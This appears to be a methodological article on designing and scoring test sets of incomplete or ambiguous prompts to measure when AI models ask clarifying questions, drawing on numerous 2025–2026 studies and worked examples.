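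Stating an assumption instead of asking works only if the user reads it before any harm is done. In one *EA-Bench* task, an agent running on GPT-5.5 was buying camping equipment, and the right order depended on whether to count supplies that a friend called Sam had promised. The agent ordered four pads without asking, and only afterward told the user that it had not counted Sam's pledge. The order was wrong. The same agent passed when it had complete information.

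A model can also give a provisional result along with a question. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, treats this as a separate category from asking and waiting. This approach suits drafts, where the user loses nothing by seeing a first attempt.

The remaining option is to cover several interpretations in one reply. If someone asks "Is 30 degrees hot?", a model can say that 30°C is hot and 30°F is below freezing, which takes no longer than asking which scale they mean. This works better than asking when there are few interpretations and each answer is short.

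People seem to follow the same logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to choose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, split evenly between two categories such as cocktails and soft drinks. The customer either almost certainly wanted one category or was equally likely to want either. With eight drinks, participants asked what the customer wanted more often when the preference was unclear. With four drinks, uncertainty didn't credibly change how often they asked, but they listed every drink more often.

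Tsvilodub and colleagues model this with expected regret, the average loss from acting now rather than with full information. The threshold rule makes the same comparison when *q* = 1, since asking is then better if the expected regret of a guess, (1 − *p*)(*R* + *L*), is greater than *c*. In their model an ideal reply is worth 1, and the penalty for listing every drink, fitted to participants' choices, was 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight. When the preference is unclear, listing everything is the best reply short of asking, so its penalty is also the expected regret. In the fitted model, a question becomes more likely than not when expected regret exceeds 0.18, as it does with eight drinks but not with four.

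### How often people ask

In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether people ask more when a mistake would be worse. They had 120 people read scenes such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask or to act, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when the instruction became uncertain, but having three options instead of two made no further difference. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised the rating by only about 4 points. The threshold rule would predict a stronger effect of stakes, but the participants were only imagining these situations and faced no real consequences for a mistake.

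In real conversations, people question unclear references much less than this suggests. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues in which one person told another what to build in the video game Minecraft. Experts marked phrases such as "that" or "the red end" that could refer to more than one thing. Madge and colleagues found only one case in which a builder's later question came close to asking about such a phrase. The builders' questions were mostly about the task, such as "what color blocks?". They also often placed some blocks and then checked with "like that?".

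Many of the unclear phrases didn't need a clarifying question. In "that's perfect", it makes no difference what "that" refers to. When the referent did matter, a wrong guess was easy to fix, because the instructor could correct the builder and the builder could remove a misplaced block. Still, a wrong guess could mean extra work. In one dialogue, the builder misread "the previous one" and had to redo the work.

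Language models asked about ambiguous references to objects in the game more often than people did. Llama 3.3 70B asked about five of them, while the human builders asked about none. But the models' instructions required them to include a question if anything was potentially unclear, so this isn't a fair comparison of how readily each asks.

People can also guess well when they share the speaker's context. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated drones with help from a voice assistant. One version of the assistant left out details the listener should already know, for example saying "battery low" without naming the drone. After such alerts, the listener's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas someone relying on the message alone would have been right 29.0% of the time.

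The difference came from what the listeners already knew. A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the coming problems, and the assistant worded its alerts accordingly. Even so, the share of problems that listeners caught fell from 97.3% for fully specified alerts to 72.7% for the vaguest. The listeners couldn't ask questions, so the study measured how well they guessed, not whether they would have preferred to ask. A stress set removes this kind of shared context, so the 29% figure is a better guide to its prompts than the 92.7%.

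A good guesser also needs to know whether the speaker leaves things out on purpose. The block game in *When Contextual Inference Fails* has two speakers who omit information equally often. Pragmatic Pia omits a colour or number only when the builder can infer it from the previous step, so continuing with the same colour is always right. Literal Lisa sometimes omits one by mistake, and the same inference is right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Asking is better when a guess has less than a 75% chance of being right, so a builder who knows the speakers should ask only Lisa, whenever her instruction is incomplete.

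No model did this. These are the average numbers of questions that each model asked about the 20 instructions from each speaker, 12 of them incomplete:

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

Gemini used almost 60 points on unnecessary questions to Pia. GPT-5.1 asked Lisa too few questions, although it could tell the two speakers apart. When the researchers asked for confidence ratings instead of letting the models ask questions, GPT-5.1 lowered its ratings for Lisa's incomplete instructions more than either of the other models did. The models asked less when questions used up points. In a pilot without that deduction, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction.

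Human participants asked Lisa questions on 37.1% of trials and Pia on 27.5%, which shows that people distinguish between the speakers. These rates don't measure how often people would ask in the game itself, because they cover only the half of participants who asked at least once, and nobody answered their questions.

### Which gaps need a question

Researchers disagree about which incomplete prompts to label as needing a question. Some label every prompt with the kind of gap they are testing, while others label only those where the gap changes the outcome.

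Tao and colleagues take the strict view. Their benchmark records a missed ambiguity if an agent answers without asking when several candidates fit, even if the answer is correct. The case for this is that a lucky guess doesn't show that the agent noticed the gap, and the same habit could produce a wrong answer next time. The label also depends only on the prompt and the available information, so the test's author doesn't have to estimate *p* or judge how harmful a mistake would be. *When and What to Ask* (2026) adds that in fields such as medicine and mathematics, a single omitted detail can change the correct answer.

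The main objection is that people leave something out of almost every request. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia, and that a model may do better to answer directly when one reading dominates. They gave GPT-3, a very old model, ambiguous factual questions with and without clarification. When every possible reading counted equally, clarification raised accuracy by 18 points, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they weighted the readings by what people usually meant, it raised accuracy by only 10 points, from 51.8% to 61.8%. In the block game, a question has to raise the chance of success by 25 points to be worth asking. By that standard, always asking for clarification would have been a mistake in both cases.

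Pu and colleagues test which gaps matter by removing information from a complete task and running agents on it several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and the results vary, and benign if every run succeeds. They discard cases where the deletion has created a different but complete task, such as when "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which needs no question. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign, and 18 had become new tasks. Benign gaps would probably be more common in ordinary requests, because the researchers favoured removing details that seemed important and hard to guess.

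The weakness of this method is that the label depends on the agents in the trial. A gap that is benign for a model that knows the usual default may be critical for one that doesn't. A few successful runs may also be luck, a problem the strict view avoids.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, apply the outcome view to both the choice of prompts and the scoring. Their benchmark, RegretBench, keeps a question only if its wording is visibly ambiguous, no single reading dominates, and clarification would change the answer. A model scores 1 for identifying what the user meant and 0 otherwise, with deductions for the length of its replies and for unhelpful questions. Its regret is how far its score falls below that of a reference strategy that can use the same set of questions. They divide this gap by the reference strategy's advantage over answering immediately, so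 0 means the model matches the reference and 1 means it does no better than answering immediately.

This scoring separates models that success rate alone would not. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the intended meaning in just over 79% of conversations, but GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 turns and a normalised regret of 0.58, while Llama 4 Scout averaged 2.1 turns and 0.97. After the penalty for extra turns, Llama 4 Scout did hardly better than a model that never asked. However, a wrong answer in RegretBench earns zero rather than a negative score (*L* = 0), so the scoring fits the draft better than the deletion. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

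The choice of labels can also change which method looks best. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) tests a method for judging whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. It beat simpler methods by more than 10 points on some sets of open-ended questions, but did much worse than a simple rating by a language model on two other benchmarks. The paper attributes the difference to the lack of an agreed definition of "enough".

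### A labelling rule

For the three prompt types, the two views mostly agree, because a missing text or an unknown referent nearly always changes the outcome. An author can label each prompt by working through four steps and stopping at the first that applies:

1. If the missing piece is available to the model, label the prompt "no question needed".
2. If every plausible way of filling the gap leads to the same acceptable result, label it "no question needed".
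3. If a guess is likely enough to be right at the stated costs, or one short reply can cover every reading, label it "question optional". A silent assumption still counts as a fault here, because a stated one costs almost nothing.
4. Otherwise, label it "question needed".

The table shows how the rule applies to each type:

| Type | Question needed | Question optional | No question needed |
|---|---|---|---|
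| Missing-object command | "Translate into French." with no text anywhere | None, because a text has no default | "Translate into French." just after the model has drafted a letter |
| Deictic reference | "Delete this one." with two files that fit | "Is this one a fruit?" with a photo of a tomato and a carrot: the model can answer for both | "Fix this." above a single broken function |
| Continuity instruction | "Same format as last time." with no record of last time | "Turn these notes into an update, usual length." with the notes included: the model can write a page and say that it assumed the length | "Continue." after an unfinished list |

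Step 3 requires an estimate of *p*, and annotators won't always agree on it. The threshold should also depend on the action. A 70% guess is good enough for a draft but not for a deletion. Likewise, the model should ask before acting on "Send it to the usual people", even if it has a fairly good idea who they are.

The author can label each prompt both for whether something is missing and for whether it matters, and report the score under each label. Suppose all 120 prompts in a set have a gap, but 12 of the gaps wouldn't change the result. A model asks about 2 of those 12 prompts and 84 of the other 108. Under the strict view, its hit rate is 86 out of 120, or 72%. Under the outcome view, it is 84 out of 108, or 78%, and the other two questions count as false alarms.

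## Writing and checking the prompts

A stress set is easiest to build from request frames. A frame is one request written in several versions that differ only in the information they give the model. For example, a hypothetical set might have 120 frames, 40 for each of the three prompt types. Each frame has one version that leaves out the necessary information, one that includes it, and one that puts irrelevant text in its place, so the set contains 360 prompts.

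The user's final message is identical in all three versions of a frame. Anything that differs goes in an earlier turn, where the user pastes a text and the assistant replies "Got it." Here is one frame of each type:

| | Missing-object command | Deictic reference | Continuity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message in every version | "Cut to 20 words." | "How much is the second one?" | "Same format as last time. March 140 visitors, April 155." |
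| Earlier text, information missing | None | None | None |
| Earlier text, information supplied | "The library will close at noon on Friday so that staff can move the children's section to the ground floor. It will reopen on Monday at nine. Until then, readers can return books through the slot by the side door." | "Tents in stock: Heron, £80; Lapwing, £95; Plover, £120." | "My last report: VISITORS. January: 120. February: 131. Change: +11." |
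| Earlier text, irrelevant | "Thanks, the parcel came this morning. The neighbour signed for it, and nothing inside was broken or missing." | "The shop has moved its tents upstairs, next to the boots." | "The museum café opens at ten, except on Sundays." |
| Right reply when supplied | The notice in 20 words or fewer | "£95" | "VISITORS. March: 140. April: 155. Change: +15." |
| Right reply otherwise | Ask for the text | Ask which item the user means | Ask for the last report |

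The author should write the supplied version first and confirm that a model can carry out the request. Removing the earlier turn then produces the missing version, and the supplied version is its matched control. Because the final message doesn't change, a model can't tell from the wording of that message which version it has. It could still tell from the presence of an earlier turn. The irrelevant version guards against this because it also has an earlier turn, but the model still needs to ask.

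Adding irrelevant text to a command with a missing object takes some care, because almost any text could be the object. The message about the parcel has only 18 words, so it can't be the text to cut to 20. "Translate into French." is harder to use, since a model could reasonably translate any English text that came before it.

*CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about Korean law, has a similar design. Its 279 questions come with all the statutes needed for the answer, with only some of them, or with a statute that resembles the right one but doesn't settle the case.

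Some of the irrelevant texts should share a topic with the request, as the one about tents does. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained small models to decide whether evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. When every "not enough" example in training contained only a marker for absent evidence, the model recognised that marker perfectly but recognised none of 54 test cases in which the evidence was on topic but incomplete. Training on unrelated passages raised the share it recognised to 22%, and training on related but insufficient ones raised it to almost 70%.

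A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled the on-topic cases well until the researchers trained it on the marker alone. A developer therefore has more reason to include all three versions when training a model on a stress set than when only testing with it.

### Ways of making a gap

An author who writes incomplete prompts from scratch controls their type, length and subject. But the prompts will reflect that author's idea of how people leave things out, and the author still has to write a matched control for each one. Other methods start from existing material.

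Pu and colleagues delete information from fully specified agent tasks. A language model lists the pieces that could be deleted and scores each for criticality (would a wrong value make the task fail?) and guessability (could the agent recover the right value anyway?). Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1, and a piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of an input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find the file by listing the folder.

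The model can then delete the piece, replace it with vague wording or replace it with a generic phrase. The table shows what happened to a request to format a spreadsheet, along with the share of all the altered office tasks on which an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash failed every time:

| Method | Colour of the header cells | Alignment of the values | Tasks that always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
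| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered" | |
| Delete | Not mentioned | "in their cells" | 63% |
| Make vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered" | 76% |
| Make generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" | 65% |

Each method can distort the request. Deletion produced an instruction to make sure all values "are in their cells", which no user would write. The phrase "an appropriate color" arguably invites the agent to choose, so a guess would be fair. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases such as "the file" lead agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while agents may notice a complete deletion more easily. If so, deictic references may be harder for models than missing-object commands.

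*PROSE* (2026) deletes facts from criminal cases to study a bias towards guilty verdicts. Its editing rules would suit any deletion. The editor may not replace a deleted fact with a statement that it didn't happen. The editor also records the exact words removed, what the text no longer establishes, and why the remaining facts can't fill the gap.

*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) contains 58 base legal queries and 144 incomplete variants of them, two or three for each, all annotated by practising attorneys. A similar query in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes a goat that injured two farmhands but omits who owned the goat and which state's law applies. Such variants keep most of the case constant, but someone who knew the whole story still wrote them. A client who didn't realise that ownership mattered might describe the incident quite differently.

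The ten models tested on *InsufficiencyBench* were poor at identifying what was missing. Their median recall, the share of the missing elements that a model found, was 0.44. None scored above 0.46 on F₂, which combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of reported missing elements that were really missing. F₂ is calculated as 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight. No model both recognised the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly, which could not have been found using a set without complete queries.

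Prompts can also be made from test questions with known answers. For AskBench, the benchmark in *When and What to Ask*, a language model removed or blurred details in existing questions and listed what it had taken out. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. The set has 400 such questions, 100 from each of four older benchmarks. Because the answers are known, a scorer can check whether asking led to the correct answer.

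The drawback is that a model can often answer without the removed details. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 57% of the questions right but obtained all the missing details in only 12% of its conversations, so it answered at least 44% of the questions correctly without having all of them. It may have worked from the multiple-choice options or remembered the original question, or the details may not have mattered. In a review of 50 questions, five lists of removed details were incomplete and six contained items too vague to check.

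Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*, added unclear questions to the end of existing conversations about document collections. They placed three quarters of the questions after a conversation on the same or a similar topic, and the rest after one on a different topic, to imitate a user who changes the subject. This gives the prompt a realistic history, which suits deictic references and continuity instructions because people usually send these late in a conversation.

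The join can sound unnatural, however, and the earlier turns may happen to contain the missing information. Rosenthal and colleagues filtered out cases where this happened. Models did poorly on the remaining unclear questions. They usually answered based on a plausible but unconfirmed reading, even though they had been instructed to say when they needed clarification.

Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the most exact method in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*. They copy a recording of "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street" and replace "fifteen" with silence in the copy. The original is the matched control, with the same voice, room and remaining words. Added noise would be less reliable, because the agent might still make out the number.

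Ivry and colleagues illustrate the method with invented results for ten pairs of conversations. With the number silenced, eight of the ten conversations end with the right order, but in two of these the agent guessed the number. Any guess counts as a violation, which leaves six successes, compared with nine for the original recordings. The method's weakness is that an agent could react to the audible dropout instead of to the missing information, since a speaker who forgets to give the number doesn't leave a gap exactly as long as the word.

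In the 120 example frames, the final message never contained the missing piece, so it has neither an odd sentence nor a noticeable gap. But the frames distort real use in another way, because people often put the text and the instruction in one message.

### Checking the gaps by hand

The author may be wrong about what a prompt lacks, so other people need to check. Annotators should see each prompt as the model will receive it, along with a description of any tools or memory the model has. They write down what the model still needs, if anything, and say whether a reasonable default exists. Their answer about the default helps the author decide between "question needed" and "question optional" under the labelling rule.

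An annotator who has seen the supplied version of a frame already knows what the missing version lacks. To avoid this, six annotators can work in three pairs, with each pair judging only one version of each frame. Each pair reads 40 missing, 40 supplied and 40 irrelevant versions.

To measure agreement on what is missing, another person can judge whether the two descriptions in each pair name the same thing. The author then reports how often the descriptions match each other and how often they match the author's own record.

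For the yes-or-no judgement about defaults, the share of matching answers can be misleading. If almost every prompt has no default, two annotators who always answered "no" without reading would agree almost perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept the same overall proportions of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

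Suppose two annotators judge 80 incomplete prompts. Both say "no default" for 64 and both say "default" for 8. They disagree on the other 8, with each saying "default" for 4 of them. They agree on 72 of 80, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. Each says "default" for 12 of 80, or 15%, so *p*ₑ = 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90.

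Qiu and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed on 94.8% of judgements about whether evidence was really insufficient, with a kappa of 0.74. Anyone building a stress set should report both measures for each prompt type, using the answers annotators gave before they discussed disagreements.

This check can catch many errors. Qiu and colleagues checked 250 supposedly insufficient items and found that 10.8% were invalid, for example because the evidence did settle the claim. At that rate, about 26 of the 240 incomplete prompts in the example set would need rewriting. If one version of a frame fails, the author should repair or replace the whole frame so that every incomplete prompt keeps its control.

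A language model is a poor substitute for the annotators. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written clinical notes, argues that a model judge has nothing to point to when a statement is missing, as it does when one is wrong. Its verification panel upheld 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions. An automatic search for better instructions led to one that had the judge list items to check one by one. A stress-set author could likewise ask a model to list everything the task requires and quote where the prompt supplies it, which might serve as an extra check on the annotators' work.

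### Trial runs

Trial runs test whether a gap matters in practice. The prompt author should begin with the versions that supply the missing information, because a model that fails with all the information will fail without it too. Pu and colleagues kept only coding tasks that each of three reference models solved at least once in three attempts.

They then ran each shortened task several times, usually three, and recorded which of its checkpoints each run passed. The pattern of passes and failures determines whether a gap counts as outcome-critical, divergent or benign. If all the runs fail in the same way, a language model checks whether they completed the shortened request as written. If they did, the shortened request counts as a new task.

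Three runs can easily mislead. If an agent guesses correctly 30% of the time, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three runs will fail and the gap will look outcome-critical. With ten runs, the chance drops to about 3%.

In a second kind of trial, the agent can ask a simulated user for the missing information. If success returns, the gap was probably what caused the failure. The table shows some results for outcome-critical tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded:

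| Tasks | Model | Complete | With gap | With gap, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0% | 71% |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 45% | 48% |
| Office work | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 7% | 20% |

The first two rows are what an author would want. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved almost half of the coding tasks that were supposed to be impossible without the missing information, so a label based on some agents' runs may not hold for others. It gained little from being able to ask, probably because it asked in only 11% of its coding runs. In the office tasks, asking recovered much less of the lost success, and the trial doesn't show whether the questions or the tasks were the cause.

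Benign gaps are worth keeping and labeling separately because they show whether a model asks unnecessary questions. In the tool tasks, 20% of the gaps were benign, yet GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all runs, so it must have asked in at least about 85% of the runs with benign gaps. The agents were told that the task might be missing critical information, which encouraged them to ask.

For the 120 frames, a trial can be simpler. The author sends the missing version ten times, tells the model to give its best answer without asking, and compares the replies with the right reply to the supplied version. If the model repeatedly answers "£95" without the list of tents, something in the prompt is revealing the answer.

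### Prompts that only look complete

An author might check only whether repeated replies agree, without comparing them with a known answer. This assumes that a model will give several different answers to an incomplete prompt because the prompt allows several readings. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this assumption on programming tasks in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They asked three models for up to 25 programs per task and grouped programs that gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

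Models often misread a task the same way every time. One task asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest integer. On 11% of the original tasks in MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems, GPT-4.1 mini wrote ten matching but wrong programs. This rose to 32% when the descriptions left out a requirement. A check based on agreement would have passed all of these tasks as complete.

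More samples help only a little. On the original MBPP tasks, going from 10 programs to 25 reduced the share of tasks with matching wrong answers from 11.1% to 8.5%. A tester would need about 300 matching programs in a row to be 95% confident that the model would give a different one less than 1% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05), and all 300 could still be wrong.

Wrong answers that agree with each other also don't always mean that the prompt has a gap. On LiveCodeBench, a set of much harder problems, they were about as common with the original descriptions as with the underspecified ones. The main cause there seems to be the difficulty of the problems.

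Controls borrowed from existing benchmarks can also be underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for underspecified questions in four popular question-answering benchmarks. The model flagged 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of FRAMES, whose questions require several steps. The question in the paper's title doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as "richest".

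These shares are rough, because the classifier was right only 71% of the time on one labelled set and 77% on another that an expert had checked. If it wrongly flagged 23% of complete questions, it would flag more of a set with no gaps than the 15.9% it flagged in TriviaQA, so the TriviaQA figure could be largely errors. Some of the flags are also debatable. The classifier flagged one FRAMES question because historians disagree about which disease killed a composer's father, but that is a factual dispute the user couldn't settle.

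Huang and colleagues also had models rewrite the flagged questions to remove the gaps. GPT-4o's score on questions from HotpotQA, another of the benchmarks, rose from 35% to 52%. The rewriting models could see the correct answers, so some of the gain may come from hints in the new wording.

Incomplete controls can make good behaviour look like a mistake. If 16% of the 120 controls in the example set had a gap that nobody noticed, a perfect model would ask about 19 of them and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 16%. Annotators should therefore check the controls as carefully as the under-specified prompts.

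### Splitting and publishing the set

Developers may use part of a stress set to adjust a model or its instructions, and the rest to test the result. The author should split the set by frame, so that all three versions of a request stay on the same side. Otherwise "How much is the second one?" could appear in both training and the test. Qiu and colleagues give every item a group label for this purpose and never show it to the model. Near-copies such as "Cut to 20 words." and "Cut to 30 words." should also share a group.

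The author should also keep some frames private, because published prompts can end up in training data. In the example, the author could publish 30 frames of each type and hold back ten, chosen at random, which makes 270 public prompts and 90 private ones. If a later model does much better on the public frames than on the private ones, the public frames may have been in its training data. Small differences are weak evidence of this, because ten frames contain only 20 prompts that need a question, so a single frame can change the hit rate for its type by 10 percentage points. The author could also write new frames after a model's training data ends. Richter and Papadakis did the equivalent by using LiveCodeBench problems from after their models' cut-off date.

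Each public prompt needs a record that lets other people check it. Pu and colleagues publish the original and shortened prompts, the text they removed, the questions they expect, the class of the gap and the results of the trial runs. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting how the author made each gap, so that readers can see whether a good score comes only from the easy kind. Here is what a record might contain for the missing version of the frame about tents:

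| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frame and version | Deictic 17, information missing |
| Set-up | Empty chat, no tools or stored memory |
| Final message | "How much is the second one?" |
| How the author made the gap | Removed an earlier turn |
| Removed text | "Tents in stock: Heron, £80; Lapwing, £95; Plover, £120." |
| Expected question | Which item do you mean? |
| Label | Question needed |
| Annotators' answers before discussion | "The list of items"; "What 'the second one' is". No default (both) |
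| Trial runs | 0 of 10 correct without asking |

The author should also publish how many frames each check removed, and which models took part in the trial runs. If the author dropped frames because those models guessed the missing information, the set will be harder for them than for other models, and comparing them with other models will be unfair.

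## Running the test and scoring the replies

The same model can ask on most of a stress set under one set-up and on almost none of it under another, so the tester has to report the set-up along with the score. These settings should be the same for every model in a comparison:

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the date of the run |
| System prompt | The full text, or that there was none |
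| Earlier turns | Everything the model received before the final message |
| Memory and tools | Which ones were on, and what they could reach |
| Reasoning | The effort level, or that reasoning was off |
| Output | The sampling temperature and the maximum length of a reply |
| Repeats | How many times each prompt ran, each time in a new conversation |

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) report their run date and model settings in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They ran GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 8 October 2026 with low reasoning effort. They limited replies from these models to 4,096 tokens and replies from their open models to 512. In a stress set, that difference could matter because a short limit can cut off a question at the end of a long reply.

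Results from testing a model directly may not apply to a chat app built on it, because the app usually adds its own system prompt and often a memory.

Repeats show how consistently a model behaves. A model that asks on three of five repeats of a prompt scores 0.6 on it. But repeats can't replace frames, because five replies to "Cut to 20 words." are evidence about only one request.

### Whether the instructions mention asking

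The tester also has to decide what to tell the model about asking. There are three basic conditions, and each measures something different:

| Condition | Added instruction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | None | How often the model asks by default |
| Permitted | "You may ask a question if you need more information." | How well the model chooses when to ask |
| Required | "You must ask a question before you start." | Whether the model asks for the right thing |

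Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran all three on models that can read images. Each of their 654 items pairs an image with an instruction that has a hidden problem. The instruction might mention an object that isn't in the picture, refer to "the computer" when there are two, rely on a page that contradicts itself, or ask for something impossible. A reply scored a point if it pointed out the problem or asked a question that showed awareness of it. These are the results for four of the six models, all of them now old:

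| Model | Score, asking not mentioned | Score, permitted | Score, required | How often it asked when permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 32.8% | 94.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 58.2% | 96.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 53.4% | 62.9% | 58.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 80.3% | 66.9% | 91.1% |

Permission to ask questions barely changed o3's score, because it rarely asked any. When it did ask, 98.9% of its questions were about the hidden problem. Running only the first condition would have shown that o3 usually missed or ignored the problem, but not that it could nearly always ask a good question when required to.

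Yan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models recognise problems but suppress them. The required condition is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an instruction to ask a question implies that there is something to ask about. It may therefore prompt the model to search for problems when it otherwise wouldn't have.

When permitted to ask questions, InternVL asked about 91% of the items. Every item had a problem, so the model may have recognized the problems, or it may ask about nearly everything. Only matched controls, which are similar items without the problem, can separate these explanations.

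In the required condition, an obedient model asks a question even when the prompt is complete, so complete prompts can't serve as controls. The tester can therefore run this condition on the incomplete prompts alone and score only what the model asks for. With 120 prompts of each kind and five repeats, the other two conditions take 2,400 runs in total and the required condition takes 600.

The wording of the permission also affects which replies a model can give. Yan and colleagues told models to give either a question or an answer, but not both. This makes replies easy to score, but it rules out a provisional draft with a question attached. A tester who wants to see the full range of replies should leave the format open.

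An instruction such as "ask if you are uncertain" counts as permission to ask, not a requirement, because the model still decides whether it is uncertain. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow this instruction. A model sees three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and has to pick the right grid.

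The researchers ran each round five times without allowing questions. They took the most common answer as the model's choice and measured the model's confidence as the share of the five runs that gave that answer. Then they ran each round once more, telling the model it must ask if it was uncertain. If the model follows the rule, it should ask mostly in the rounds where its confidence was low.

To some extent, GPT-5-mini asked more often in rounds it found hard. It asked in 13% of rounds, and in the earlier runs it had been right on 71% of those, compared with 91% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in 24% of rounds, but it had been right on 78% of those, compared with 77% overall. On the full dataset, which GPT-5-mini didn't play, Qwen2.5-VL-72B did ask somewhat more about rounds it found hard. It had been right on 63% of the rounds it asked about, compared with 71% overall. A smaller Qwen model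 was right only about half the time and almost never asked.

This method doesn't need an author to decide which prompts require a question, so it suits prompts labelled "question optional". Its weakness is how it measures confidence. The smaller Qwen model's five answers agreed 88% of the time on average, but it chose the right grid in only 53% of rounds. A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, as Richter and Papadakis found with programs.

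### Coding the replies

Five codes cover the replies to an incomplete prompt. Here they are for "Cut to 20 words." with no text:

| Code | Example | Counts as asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | "Please paste the text you want me to cut." | Yes |
| Question plus answer | A sample notice about a school fair, then "Can you send me your own text?" | Yes, but report it separately |
| Stated assumption | "No text came through, so I've assumed you want an example", then a sample notice | No |
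| Silent assumption | A notice about an invented shop sale | No |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | No |

Supplied versions need one more code, for a reply that simply does the task.

Researchers disagree about how to score a reply that contains both an answer and a question. Su and Cardie count it as asking, while Gupta and Tanwisuth require the model to ask before it acts. The right rule depends on the task. It makes sense to count the question when the answer is a draft, but not when the model has already deleted a file or sent a message, because the question then comes too late.

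Whether replies that both ask and answer count as hits can change the result a lot. If a model asks on 108 of 120 prompts, but 18 of those replies also contain an answer, its hit rate is 90% if those 18 count and 75% if they don't. Reporting the two codes separately lets readers apply either rule.

Some replies are harder to code:

- A closing offer, such as "Would you like it shorter?" after a finished notice, doesn't count as asking. The model has treated the task as done and doesn't need the reply.
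- A question in hidden reasoning doesn't count either, because the user never sees it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, similarly count explicit requests to the user but not an agent's checks of its own work.
- A question about the wrong thing, such as "Formal or informal?" when the text is missing, counts as asking if the model waits for the answer, but it gets a second label, "wrong target".
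- A bare statement, such as "There is no text here", isn't a request. It counts as a refusal, with a label to show that the model named the gap.

Wrong-target questions must count because the same rule has to apply to both versions of a frame. A model that opens every conversation by asking about tone, for example, will ask on 100% of both the missing and the supplied prompts, which correctly shows that its questions have nothing to do with the gap. Counting only well-aimed questions on the missing prompts but any question on the supplied ones would be unfair to the model.

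The tester can then report how many of the questions on missing prompts had the right target. A simple way to check a question is to see whether a direct answer to it would fill the gap. An open question such as "What would you like me to fix?" can pass. But in the colour game, Qwen2.5-VL-72B responded to "Middle square is dark purple" with "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", which only asks the speaker to solve the problem. Ali and colleagues judged 42% of its 116 questions relevant to the task.

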